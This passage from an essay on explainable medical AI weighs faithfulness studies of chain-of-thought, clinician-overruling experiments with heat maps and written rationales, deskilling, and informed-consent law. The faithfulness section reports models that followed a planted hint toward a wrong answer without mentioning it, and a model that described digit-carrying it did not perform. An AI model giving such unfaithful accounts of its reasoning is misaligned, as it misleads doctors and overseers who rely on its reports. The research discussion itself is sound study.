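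However, an institutional explanation is only as reliable as the institution, as hospitals found with Epic's first sepsis model. It is also the same for every patient, so the ophthalmologist can use it to decide whether the retinal model belongs in her clinic, but not to learn why the model flagged a particular patient's eye. London could accept nearly all of this kind of explanation, since it consists mostly of the testing and monitoring he already asks for.

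### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next step. A rationale that comes after the answer therefore can't have produced it. Reasoning that comes first, known as a chain of thought, can affect the answer, but so can calculations inside the network that never appear in the text. *The AI Black Box* (2025), an explainer from a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, suggests that a model may need to write out its reasoning to diagnose a mysterious illness, but may do so without needing to when an X-ray shows something obvious.

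Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a simple case in which a model's explanation differed from its calculation. Researchers who traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

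Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. Of the 35 about medicine, 14 depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model reached its answer. Several groups have tested whether the reasoning is a true account, mostly with questions modeled on American medical licensing exams.

One way to test a model's explanation is to remove a fact it cited and ask the question again. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this on 100 questions with three leading models from 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing the passage behind a reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six mostly smaller models on 150 questions and found that the answer changed 23% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o mini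 cited a newborn's unusual facial features and heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not.

A good doctor might produce percentages no better than these. If she diagnoses appendicitis from a fever, pain in the lower right of the abdomen and a scan, deleting the fever won't change her mind, even though she did take it into account. Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and they suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts. But we would also expect this difference if the models were usually right about clear cases, where several findings point to the same diagnosis.

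*Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a fairer test that compares how much each piece of information affects the answer with how often the model's explanations imply that it does. A score of 1 means a perfect match. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, scored 0.50, with a wide margin of error (0.18 to 0.77). The other models tested scored lower.

The strongest evidence comes from giving models a reason to choose a wrong answer, then checking whether their explanations mention it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the added line in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of its explanations.

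Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale may be incomplete, but not false, when it omits a hint. In their experiments, which were not about medicine, models given more computation were much more likely to mention the hint, doing so up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention it.

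An omission doesn't make the rest of a rationale false, but it can still do harm in a clinic. Suppose a referral letter says "probably migraine", and a language model given the letter makes the same diagnosis but cites only the patient's symptoms. If the model merely followed the letter, the doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion and count the same evidence twice.

### Checking a rationale against the patient's chart

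*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be correct and complete even if it did not cause the answer. So a rationale may be useful to a doctor even if it reveals nothing about the model.

Suppose a language model suggests that a patient's muscle weakness is due to high potassium. It cites a blood result of 6.8, well above normal, and a drug she takes that can raise potassium. Her doctor can find both in the chart and already knows what the drug does. If the rationale is right, he has good reason to act on it, even if the model picked the diagnosis at random. This is much like Chan's co-pilot, whose suggestions a doctor can confirm for himself.

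He can't infer from this that the model would have answered differently had the potassium been normal, or that nothing else influenced the answer. According to MGH's explainer, a system's explanations may look appropriate for each patient while its recommendations across patients vary with insurance status or postcode. Only an audit of many patients would show that. Tools that grade written reasoning don't solve the problem either. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a tool that scores how well a model gathers and weighs evidence in its written reasoning. The paper states that the tool does not measure whether that reasoning matches the model's computation.

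A rationale can also mislead by leaving things out, even if every statement in it is true. If something in the notes has steered a model towards heartburn, its rationale can cite the patient's burning pain after meals but omit that the pain also comes on when he climbs stairs, which suggests heart disease. To find such omissions, the doctor has to read the chart herself, which may take nearly as long as making the diagnosis without the model.

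Clinicians may have nothing in the chart to check an explanation against when the AI relies on a signal that no human can see. A language model could write a fluent paragraph about why a heart tracing suggests a weak heart. But if cardiologists can't see the signs it describes, the paragraph gives them no more reason to believe the result than the score did, and they would still need an ultrasound to check it.

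## Whether clinicians catch a model's errors

People who want AI to explain its diagnoses often say that explanations help doctors overrule a model when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, and other researchers have run similar experiments. Doctors in these experiments can overrule a model that was right, or they can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

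### How many errors a doctor has to catch

Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of cases. A doctor wrongly overrules a share *w* of its right outputs and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Then

share of final diagnoses that are right = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

and the doctor improves on the model only if

(1 − a) × c > a × w

Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. If the doctor wrongly overrules 5% of those 900 diagnoses, she introduces 45 errors, so she has to correct more than 45 of the model's 100 errors to improve on its accuracy. If the model is right about 980 patients and she wrongly overrules only 2% of those diagnoses, she introduces about 20 errors. The model made only 20 errors itself, so she would have to correct more than 98% of them.

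The formula weights all mistakes equally, but a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, so it may be sensible to overrule a model's all-clear on weaker evidence than a finding of cancer. The formula also requires the doctor to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one. Rejecting the wrong answer is enough on a yes-or-no question, but a doctor who correctly rejects "migraine" still has to work out what the patient has.

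### When the doctor and the model disagree

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80% on a yes-or-no diagnosis. If their errors are independent, then in 100 cases both are right in 72, both are wrong in 2, only the model is right in 18, and only the doctor is right in 8. The model is therefore right in 69% of the 26 cases where they disagree. A doctor who always defers to the model will be right in 90 cases, compared with 80 if she never defers. To do better than 90, she has to overrule the model in more of the 8 cases where only she is right than of the 18 where only the model is right.

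The gap in accuracy can be smaller than that. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023), an AI system recognised acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on chest X-rays with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for physicians. On the same assumptions, the AI would be right in only 57% of disagreements. But errors are seldom independent, because some images are hard for both doctors and models. If the doctor and the model in the first example were both wrong in 6 cases instead of 2, they would disagree in 18 cases, and the model would be right in 14 of those (78%).

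How common the disease is also matters. If 2% of people have it, the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the doctor's are both 80%, then a person whom the model flags but the doctor considers healthy has about a 4% chance of being ill. The doctor would usually be right to dismiss the flag, though 4% may still be high enough to justify a cheap test.

Most doctors and medical students say they would favor human judgment over an algorithm's. In a 2022 survey, *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should prevail. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025) found 18 studies in which between 64% and 86% of physicians and trainees would rely on their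 own judgment or ask a senior colleague. Asking a colleague is better than relying on one's own judgment. Suppose the colleague, like the doctor, is right 80% of the time, makes independent errors and hasn't heard either opinion. If she agrees with the doctor, the chance that the model is right falls from 69% to 36%. If she agrees with the model, it rises to 90%.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that a model's reasons can help a doctor in a similar way. In one example, a doctor chooses a treatment but the AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to carry a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the model gave ethnicity too much weight, and keep to her plan. With a black box, she has to choose between her own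 judgment, which is more likely to be wrong, and a recommendation she has no reason of her own to believe. Lim and colleagues think she would lose some integrity by giving up her judgment without knowing why it is mistaken.

How much the explanations help depends on whether they are more convincing when the model is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the doctor defers to the model only when its explanation convinces her, which happens in 90% of the 18 cases where only the model is right and 30% of the 8 where only she is. She will then be right in about 94 of the 100 cases, more than either would be alone. But if explanations convince her 90% of the time whether the model is right or wrong, she will be right in 89, slightly fewer than if she had always deferred.

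Lim and colleagues' argument is about explanations that closely match how the model works. They claim that the benefit to doctors is a reason for a hospital to prefer a model with such explanations, though the hospital has to weigh it against any loss of accuracy. Most experiments have used heat maps or written rationales, which may not match the model closely, so a poor result for these doesn't refute the argument.

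### Doctors with heat maps

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some cases without AI, three with output from an ordinary model and three with output from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to also see heat maps.

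Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. That last difference, about 2 points, could easily be chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heat maps may have prevented some of the harm, but probably not most of it. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand what an explanation means.

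Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when they saw a heat map as well as the model's score. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Every radiologist saw the model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map. Hatherley and colleagues cite this result in defence of post hoc explanations.

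Hatherley and colleagues also quote Senoner's conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That was true of factory workers in Senoner's other experiment, but not of the radiologists. Radiologists with heat maps followed 82.1% of the model's right outputs, compared with 72.4% for those without, but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong outputs, compared with 57.7%. The heat maps therefore helped because radiologists followed the model more often when it was right. Physicians interviewed in *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022) often went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow a system's rationale, which may partly explain this.

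The published percentages fit a set of 50 X-rays, 7 with lesions and 43 without, of which the model got 45 right. The figures for wrong outputs therefore come from five images. The percentages also imply that the model alone was right on about 90% of the X-rays, radiologists with heat maps on about 79%, and radiologists without them on about 71%.

Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, while the model alone found 71.4%. They also raised more false alarms. The group with heat maps flagged about 23% of the clear X-rays and the group without them flagged about 32%, compared with 7% for the model. Radiologists with heat maps raised about five extra false alarms for every extra lesion they found, which many patients would accept if a false alarm meant only another scan.

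The factory workers, who inspected electronic products at Siemens, overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong outputs and only 1.4% of its right ones when they had heat maps. Overruling at those rates would improve accuracy even if the model were right 98% of the time. But the workers also had a picture of a faultless product next to each image, so they could compare the highlighted spot with how it should look. A radiologist usually has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the suspected lesion.

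AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the most favourable result for heat maps, from a study led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the radiologists saw this wrong advice before giving their own opinion, it misled them in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

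These results are hard to interpret because the heat maps always came last. By then the radiologists had read the mammograms twice and had some experience with the AI. If the maps came from the unaltered model, they may also have contradicted the altered advice in a way that wouldn't happen with a real error.

### Doctors with written explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), tested whether a model's written reasoning helps doctors make correct diagnoses. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a scan and a short history, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4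 was an old model by the time the study appeared. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than that of the group that received only a diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning adopted 30.4% of its wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the diagnosis with only a few accompanying words adopted 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether those words were correct. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80% of cases, so some radiologists were getting better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but there was no significant benefit in the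 cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists. With step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, but the published rates imply that they found the right diagnosis in fewer than 40% of those cases.

A larger study found no such benefit for doctors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI prediction about a photograph of skin: the prediction alone, a heat map, similar images, and a written explanation by a language model. In one experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively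 Misinformed Patient*.

Among the public, written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. The explanations therefore made people follow the AI more whether or not it was right. Average accuracy was still higher with explanations than with the prediction alone, because the AI was right on about 10 of every 12 images. So an explanation can raise average accuracy without helping anyone catch an error. At these rates, written explanations would lead to higher average accuracy than the prediction alone for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time.

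The physicians were right 11.5% of the time without AI. The prediction alone raised that by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the difference could be due to chance.

Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. That is plausible, since 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers that bad advice could change. The written explanations more clearly helped the physicians match their confidence to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

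An explanation can also cite sources that a doctor can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether the passages supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

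Citations helped physicians decide when to change their minds, but not reliably. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34.0% if they didn't. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 92.0% of the time if they saw no support for CORA's, but 34.8% if they did. The last figure comes from only 23 decisions. The researchers also didn't control which citations seemed supportive, so other features of the questions may explain some of the difference.

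The physicians saw support for CORA's answer in 71% of the cases where only CORA was right and 48% of those where only the physician was right. Apparent support was therefore only weak evidence that CORA was right. Even when the physicians saw no support, CORA was right twice as often as the physician in these cases (50 compared with 25).

The results below apply the overruling formula to the two experiments that published enough figures. The model's accuracy and all of Chanda's rates are calculated from those figures.

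| Experiment | Model right | Right outputs overruled | Wrong outputs corrected | Corrections needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, score alone | 90% | 27.6% | 57.7% | More than 100% |
| Senoner and colleagues, heat map | 90% | 17.9% | 50.8% | More than 100% |
| Chanda and colleagues, citations | 87.5% | 10.4% | 33.7% | 73% |

None of these groups was more accurate overall than the model. The radiologists in Senoner's study overruled so many correct outputs that they would have been less accurate than the model even if they had corrected every wrong one.

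### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Average accuracy can rise because doctors follow correct outputs more often, as it did for Senoner's radiologists. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* that marks on the X-ray helped physicians who were not radiologists. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it didn't test whether the marks would help anyone catch a mistake.

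Whether an explanation helps a doctor catch errors depends on the task, because she may not be able to check what it points to. A factory worker who looks at the highlighted part of a circuit board can usually see whether a component is missing, but a radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow may be as unsure as before.

Less experienced doctors seem to gain more from explanations but are also easier to mislead. In Pesapane's study, wrong advice that came first misled the least experienced radiologists in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, and heat maps helped the least experienced most. This is weak evidence because the study had only two radiologists at each level, but Xu and colleagues also found that the people who deferred most to the AI had been the least accurate without it. A surgeon in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making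 in Jordan* (2026) worried that junior doctors may not feel able to question a confident but wrong answer from an AI.

The results also depend on where the errors come from. A model's real errors are often on difficult images, where the doctor is unsure too. Researchers can plant errors on easy images, where she would have known the answer on her own, so she may catch more of them. She may also become suspicious if 30% of the advice is wrong, as in Pesapane's study. In a clinic where the model errs once in 50 patients, she could see no mistakes all day and stop looking for them.

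A better test would use a model's real errors, at the rate they occur in practice, and report separately how often doctors overrule right and wrong outputs. It would need many more than five wrong outputs. It should also include an interpretable model, because a model whose reasoning doctors can follow might help them even if heat maps don't.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In their study, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation first, although this difference could be due to chance. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. In Pesapane's study, wrong advice misled radiologists nearly as often when they saw it after making their own assessment (33.9%) as when they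 saw it before (36.1%). The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first, and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the model's may also make doctors reluctant to change it. In Chanda's study, physicians failed to adopt CORA's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where their own was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which computer suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little when doctors saw them afterwards.

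There is still a good case for recording the doctor's reading of the image before she sees the model's result. Agreement between the two is then stronger evidence than if the model's result had swayed her. The hospital can also see where they disagreed and later find out which was right.

Hatherley and colleagues mention other ways to make doctors think, such as a 30-second wait before the result appears, or several recommendations instead of one. Offering several recommendations could lead doctors to miss more errors. When radiologists in a study by Spitzer and colleagues saw a list of five diagnoses, they adopted GPT-4's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, more than twice as often as with a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list discourages doctors from considering anything that isn't on it.

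*Do as AI say* (2021) suggests that doctors practise on selected cases that show a system's strengths and weaknesses. This would teach them when to overrule it, but only for weaknesses that are already known. Xu and colleagues suggest getting a second human opinion whenever the AI significantly changes a doctor's assessment. In Chanda's experiment, that could have sent at least 133 of the 736 decisions to a colleague, and only 23 of those had changed from right to wrong. A hospital might reserve second opinions for decisions where a mistake would be dangerous.

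### Loss of skill

Doctors can catch a model's errors only if they can still make the diagnosis themselves. Lim and colleagues worry that doctors who rely on an opaque model will lose their skills and then be less able to tell when to rely on it. They expect that explanations would help doctors stay in practice by making them think about the reasons for a diagnosis. They argue for this but did not test it, and the experiments above were too short to do so.

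The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop.

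If the doctors did lose skill, they did so even though they could check the AI's results. AI for colonoscopy typically draws a box around a suspicious spot on the screen, and the doctor can see whether there is a growth inside. She may get less practice at searching for growths, even if she remains good at judging the ones the AI finds.

Loss of skill could also lead to further loss. If the doctor who was right 80% of the time slips to 70%, the model will be right in 79% of their disagreements instead of 69%. She would then have more reason to defer to it and would get even less practice.

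### One wrong result and a systematic fault

Catching a wrong result protects one patient, but a model may also have a systematic fault, such as missing a disease in one group of patients, that nobody would notice from a single result. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians could discover such a fault from their patients' outcomes.

In their first experiment, 105 physicians each decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 invented patients. The physicians read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In fact the classification meant nothing, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned immediately whether each patient had recovered.

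Participants in the first experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, but the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, 118 physicians used a drug that had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47.2 for the others, but the correct rating was zero for both.

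Following the AI in the first experiment also made the AI look right. At the rates above, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only 14 of the others, because more of the first group received the drug. To notice the AI's error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among only the patients she had treated, and few people do that in their heads.

The physicians had some excuse, because they knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was reliable. Doctors in a clinic know much more about their patients, but they learn the outcome later or not at all.

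Explanations may be more useful for finding systematic faults than for catching single errors, because only one person has to notice a systematic fault. Suppose 100 doctors use a faulty model, and each has a 2% chance of recognising the fault from its heat maps and reporting it. The heat maps would do almost nothing to protect any one doctor's patients, but there would be an 87% chance that at least one doctor reported the fault. The hospital could then test the model for it.

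This only works if doctors report the errors they find. If a doctor silently overrules a wrong result, the model can make the same mistake with her colleagues' patients. The experiments with explanations measured diagnostic accuracy, not reporting, so they can't show how often explanations would lead doctors to report errors.

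## Informed consent to an unexplained diagnosis

A doctor who has good reason to trust a black-box model still needs the patient's consent before treating her based on its diagnosis. Some ethicists argue that the patient cannot properly consent if nobody can tell her how the model reached that diagnosis.

Suppose a radiologist reads a 50-year-old woman's mammogram as normal. A program like Clairity Breast then estimates from the same image that she has a 3% chance of developing breast cancer within five years, compared with an average of about 1.2% for her age. Her doctor says she could have extra MRI scans, take the drug tamoxifen for five years to lower her risk, or wait for her next mammogram.

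The argument that she can't validly consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent is valid only if the patient has the information that is material to her choice.
2. The grounds of a diagnosis are material.
3. When a diagnosis comes from a black box, the doctor cannot give its grounds.
4. Therefore the patient's consent is not valid.

A risk estimate is a forecast rather than a diagnosis, but the argument applies to both in the same way.

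### What courts count as material

Before 1972, American courts generally asked what other doctors would have told the patient. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected that test in *Canterbury v. Spence*. A surgeon had operated on 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury's back without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and Canterbury became partly paralysed. The court ruled that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding about treatment. About half of the states now use a similar test.

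The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her because she believed that most women who heard of this risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left her son severely disabled. The court added that information is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it, even if most people wouldn't.

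Both cases concerned a treatment's risks and alternatives, so the woman's doctor has to tell her about tamoxifen's side effects and the option of a scan. Some courts have gone further. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the Washington Supreme Court held that an eye doctor should have told a patient about high pressure readings in her eyes and simple further tests for glaucoma. By the same reasoning, the woman should hear about her score. But none of these courts required a doctor to explain how a test produced its result.

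The reasons for the score could still be material under *Montgomery* if the woman says she won't decide without them. Her doctor can't disclose the reasons if nobody knows them, but he can tell her they are unknown, and she can refuse treatment for that reason. People validly consent to join drug trials when nobody knows whether the drug works, provided the researchers tell them this. So the first premise is too strong if it covers information that doesn't exist. A doctor undermines his patient's consent when he hides the fact that the reasons are unknown, for example by making one up.

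### What her doctor can tell her

| Her question | The answer |
|---|---|
| How high is my risk? | If the model is right, about 30 in 1,000 women with this score will get breast cancer within five years, compared with 12 in 1,000 average women of her age |
| Who tested the model, and on whom? | Whatever the developer has published, including how many of the women resembled her |
| Does my mammogram show anything wrong? | The radiologist saw nothing |
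| What would the scans or the drug do? | The results of trials, mostly in women whom doctors chose for other reasons |
| What in the picture raised my score? | Nobody knows |
| Do I have a tiny tumour now, or tissue that may turn cancerous later? | Nobody can tell from the score, though an MRI may find a tumour |
| What could I change to lower my score? | Nobody knows |
| Will I be one of the 30? | Nobody knows, and an interpretable model couldn't say either |

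The doctor can also give the patient figures for tamoxifen. In 2019 the US Preventive Services Task Force reviewed the trials and found that the drug prevented about three in ten invasive breast cancers. Over five years, it also caused about 5 dangerous blood clots and 4 cancers of the womb lining for every 1,000 women who took it. The trials did not show that it saved lives.

Among 1,000 women with a 3% risk, tamoxifen would prevent about 9 breast cancers and cause about 9 other serious illnesses. A woman in this group could reasonably decide either way, depending on how she feels about cancer, clots and five years of possible hot flushes. Among 1,000 women with an average risk, the drug would prevent about 4 breast cancers and still cause about 9 other serious illnesses, so most of them would be wise to refuse it.

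The woman most needs to know, then, whether 3% is right for women like her. Knowing which part of the image raised the score would not tell her that. This is the best argument against the second premise, because it suggests that the model's record is more material to her choice than the reasons for its score.

### When a reason would change her choice

But the reason for the score could matter even if the 3% is exactly right. The score could be high because she has a tumour too small for the radiologist to see, or because dense tissue might be hiding one. In either case MRI is the better choice. It could also be high because something about her breasts makes a new cancer more likely. Then tamoxifen makes more sense, although it prevents only cancers that grow in response to oestrogen. If she can't find out why her score is high, she may choose the wrong option.

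Researchers could answer much of this without tracing how the model works, by following women with high scores and recording when their cancers appeared and what kind they were. In 2024 Mattie Salim and colleagues in Sweden used another AI system to choose women with normal mammograms for an MRI, and found cancer in 36 of the 559 they scanned. A woman with a high score from that system has a strong reason to choose the scan, even though nobody can tell her what the system responded to.

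So the second premise is partly right. What a high score usually means for a patient is material to her decision. How the model calculated the score usually isn't, as long as researchers have collected data on patients' outcomes, which they often haven't done for a new model.

One could object that she is consenting to a scan or a drug, not to the model's inference. Her doctor can explain that the drug, tamoxifen, works by blocking oestrogen in the breast. He could explain less about how lithium works, yet few people doubt that a patient can validly consent to taking it.

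Still, the reason for a treatment matters to consent. If a surgeon described every risk of an operation but lied about the tumour he meant to remove, the patient's consent wouldn't be valid. She needs to know how likely it is that she needs the treatment. A doctor using a black box can tell her its record of accuracy, which is one kind of ground for its diagnosis. This counts against the third premise, that a black box leaves the doctor unable to give the grounds of a diagnosis.

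### Respect for the patient

Some objections don't depend on the law. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in 2021 that doctors will have to rely on black-box systems that outperform them, and that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient look together for the decision that best fits the patient's values. A doctor who doesn't understand the reasons for a recommendation can't explain them to the patient, who then can't weigh them.

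The woman with the 3% risk can do much of the weighing herself, because the model gives her a number and she makes the choice. Bjerring and Busch's objection is stronger when a model also recommends the treatment. Chan cites Rosalind McDougall's point that such a model has to assume priorities, such as a longer life at the cost of more suffering. He adds that patients care about different things, so one may want to know about pain and another about brain fog or sexual function. A recommendation to take tamoxifen would depend on some trade-off between breast cancer and blood clots that the woman might not share.

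Chan bases his argument partly on the American Medical Association's code of ethics, which gives patients a right to ask questions about their health and have them answered. He thinks explaining bad news to a patient gives her some dignity, because she has at least some sense of why she received the news. He quotes a transplant survivor who felt doctors were deliberately hiding things when they didn't give enough information.

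However, the source of that quotation also weakens his argument, because it reports that patients trust a doctor who admits he doesn't know an answer and promises to look into it more than one who dismisses the question. The woman's doctor can admit that nobody knows what raised her score, which seems respectful enough. Chan also accepts that when a doctor's opinion differs from a black box's output, the doctor may tell the patient so, explain that the model is opaque and let her decide. She would then have one explained opinion and one unexplained one, which Chan doesn't consider a failure of respect.

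Chan's claim that explanations help patients keep to their treatment is plausible for a drug that a healthy woman must take for five years. But doctors have struggled to persuade women to take preventive drugs even when they could explain the risk. In a 2016 review, Samuel Smith and colleagues found that only about one in six women offered such drugs accepted them. The doctors usually knew why the women were at high risk, for example from their family history.

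The debate about consent often treats three duties a doctor might have as one: telling the patient that he used AI, telling her why the AI reached its result, and offering her a way to challenge that result. He could have one of these duties without the others.

### Telling her that AI was involved

The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen examined the first duty in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He imagined a surgeon who recommends removing a man's prostate and explains the operation fully, but doesn't mention that an AI system suggested it. Doctors don't normally list the lectures, articles and colleagues that shaped their advice, and Cohen concluded that American consent law generally doesn't require the surgeon to mention the AI system either, though there may be exceptions, such as when the patient asks.

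Joshua Hatherley reached a similar conclusion about ethics in 2025. He rejected four arguments for a duty to disclose the use of AI, based on its risks, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy. He also warned that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by helping others avoid accountability. For example, a hospital that had misused a model could point out that the patient knew about the model and agreed to its use.

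That is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a waiver, but a weak one for withholding the information. Disclosure also matters more when the decision depends more on the model. If a radiologist uses AI to find a lump and then sees the lump himself, the patient loses little by not hearing about the AI. But the woman with the normal mammogram has no reason to take tamoxifen other than the model's score. Her doctor could not honestly explain why he was offering it without mentioning the score, and she would probably want to know that no person had seen anything wrong.

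Some American states require disclosure of AI use by law. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A broader Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to disclose AI use by the day of treatment, except in emergencies. In California, since January 2025, messages about a patient's health written by generative AI must include a notice that AI wrote them and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them.

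In Texas, the woman's doctor must tell her that AI produced her score. California's disclosure law would apply only if AI also wrote the message telling her the score. Neither law requires the doctor to explain why the score is high.

Patients disagree about whether they want to know that AI was used in their diagnosis. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said that he doesn't ask a plumber which tool he uses. Another wanted his doctor to tell him if AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some physicians saw disclosure as part of respecting autonomy, particularly when AI contributes to a decision, while others questioned its value.

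*Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers* reports a similar split over AI in medication reviews. One carer said she would trust a family doctor who took the time to explain what the computer was showing. Other participants didn't need to hear about the AI, because they assumed Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had tested it. They were trusting the NHS itself, so their trust is justified only if it tests such tools well.

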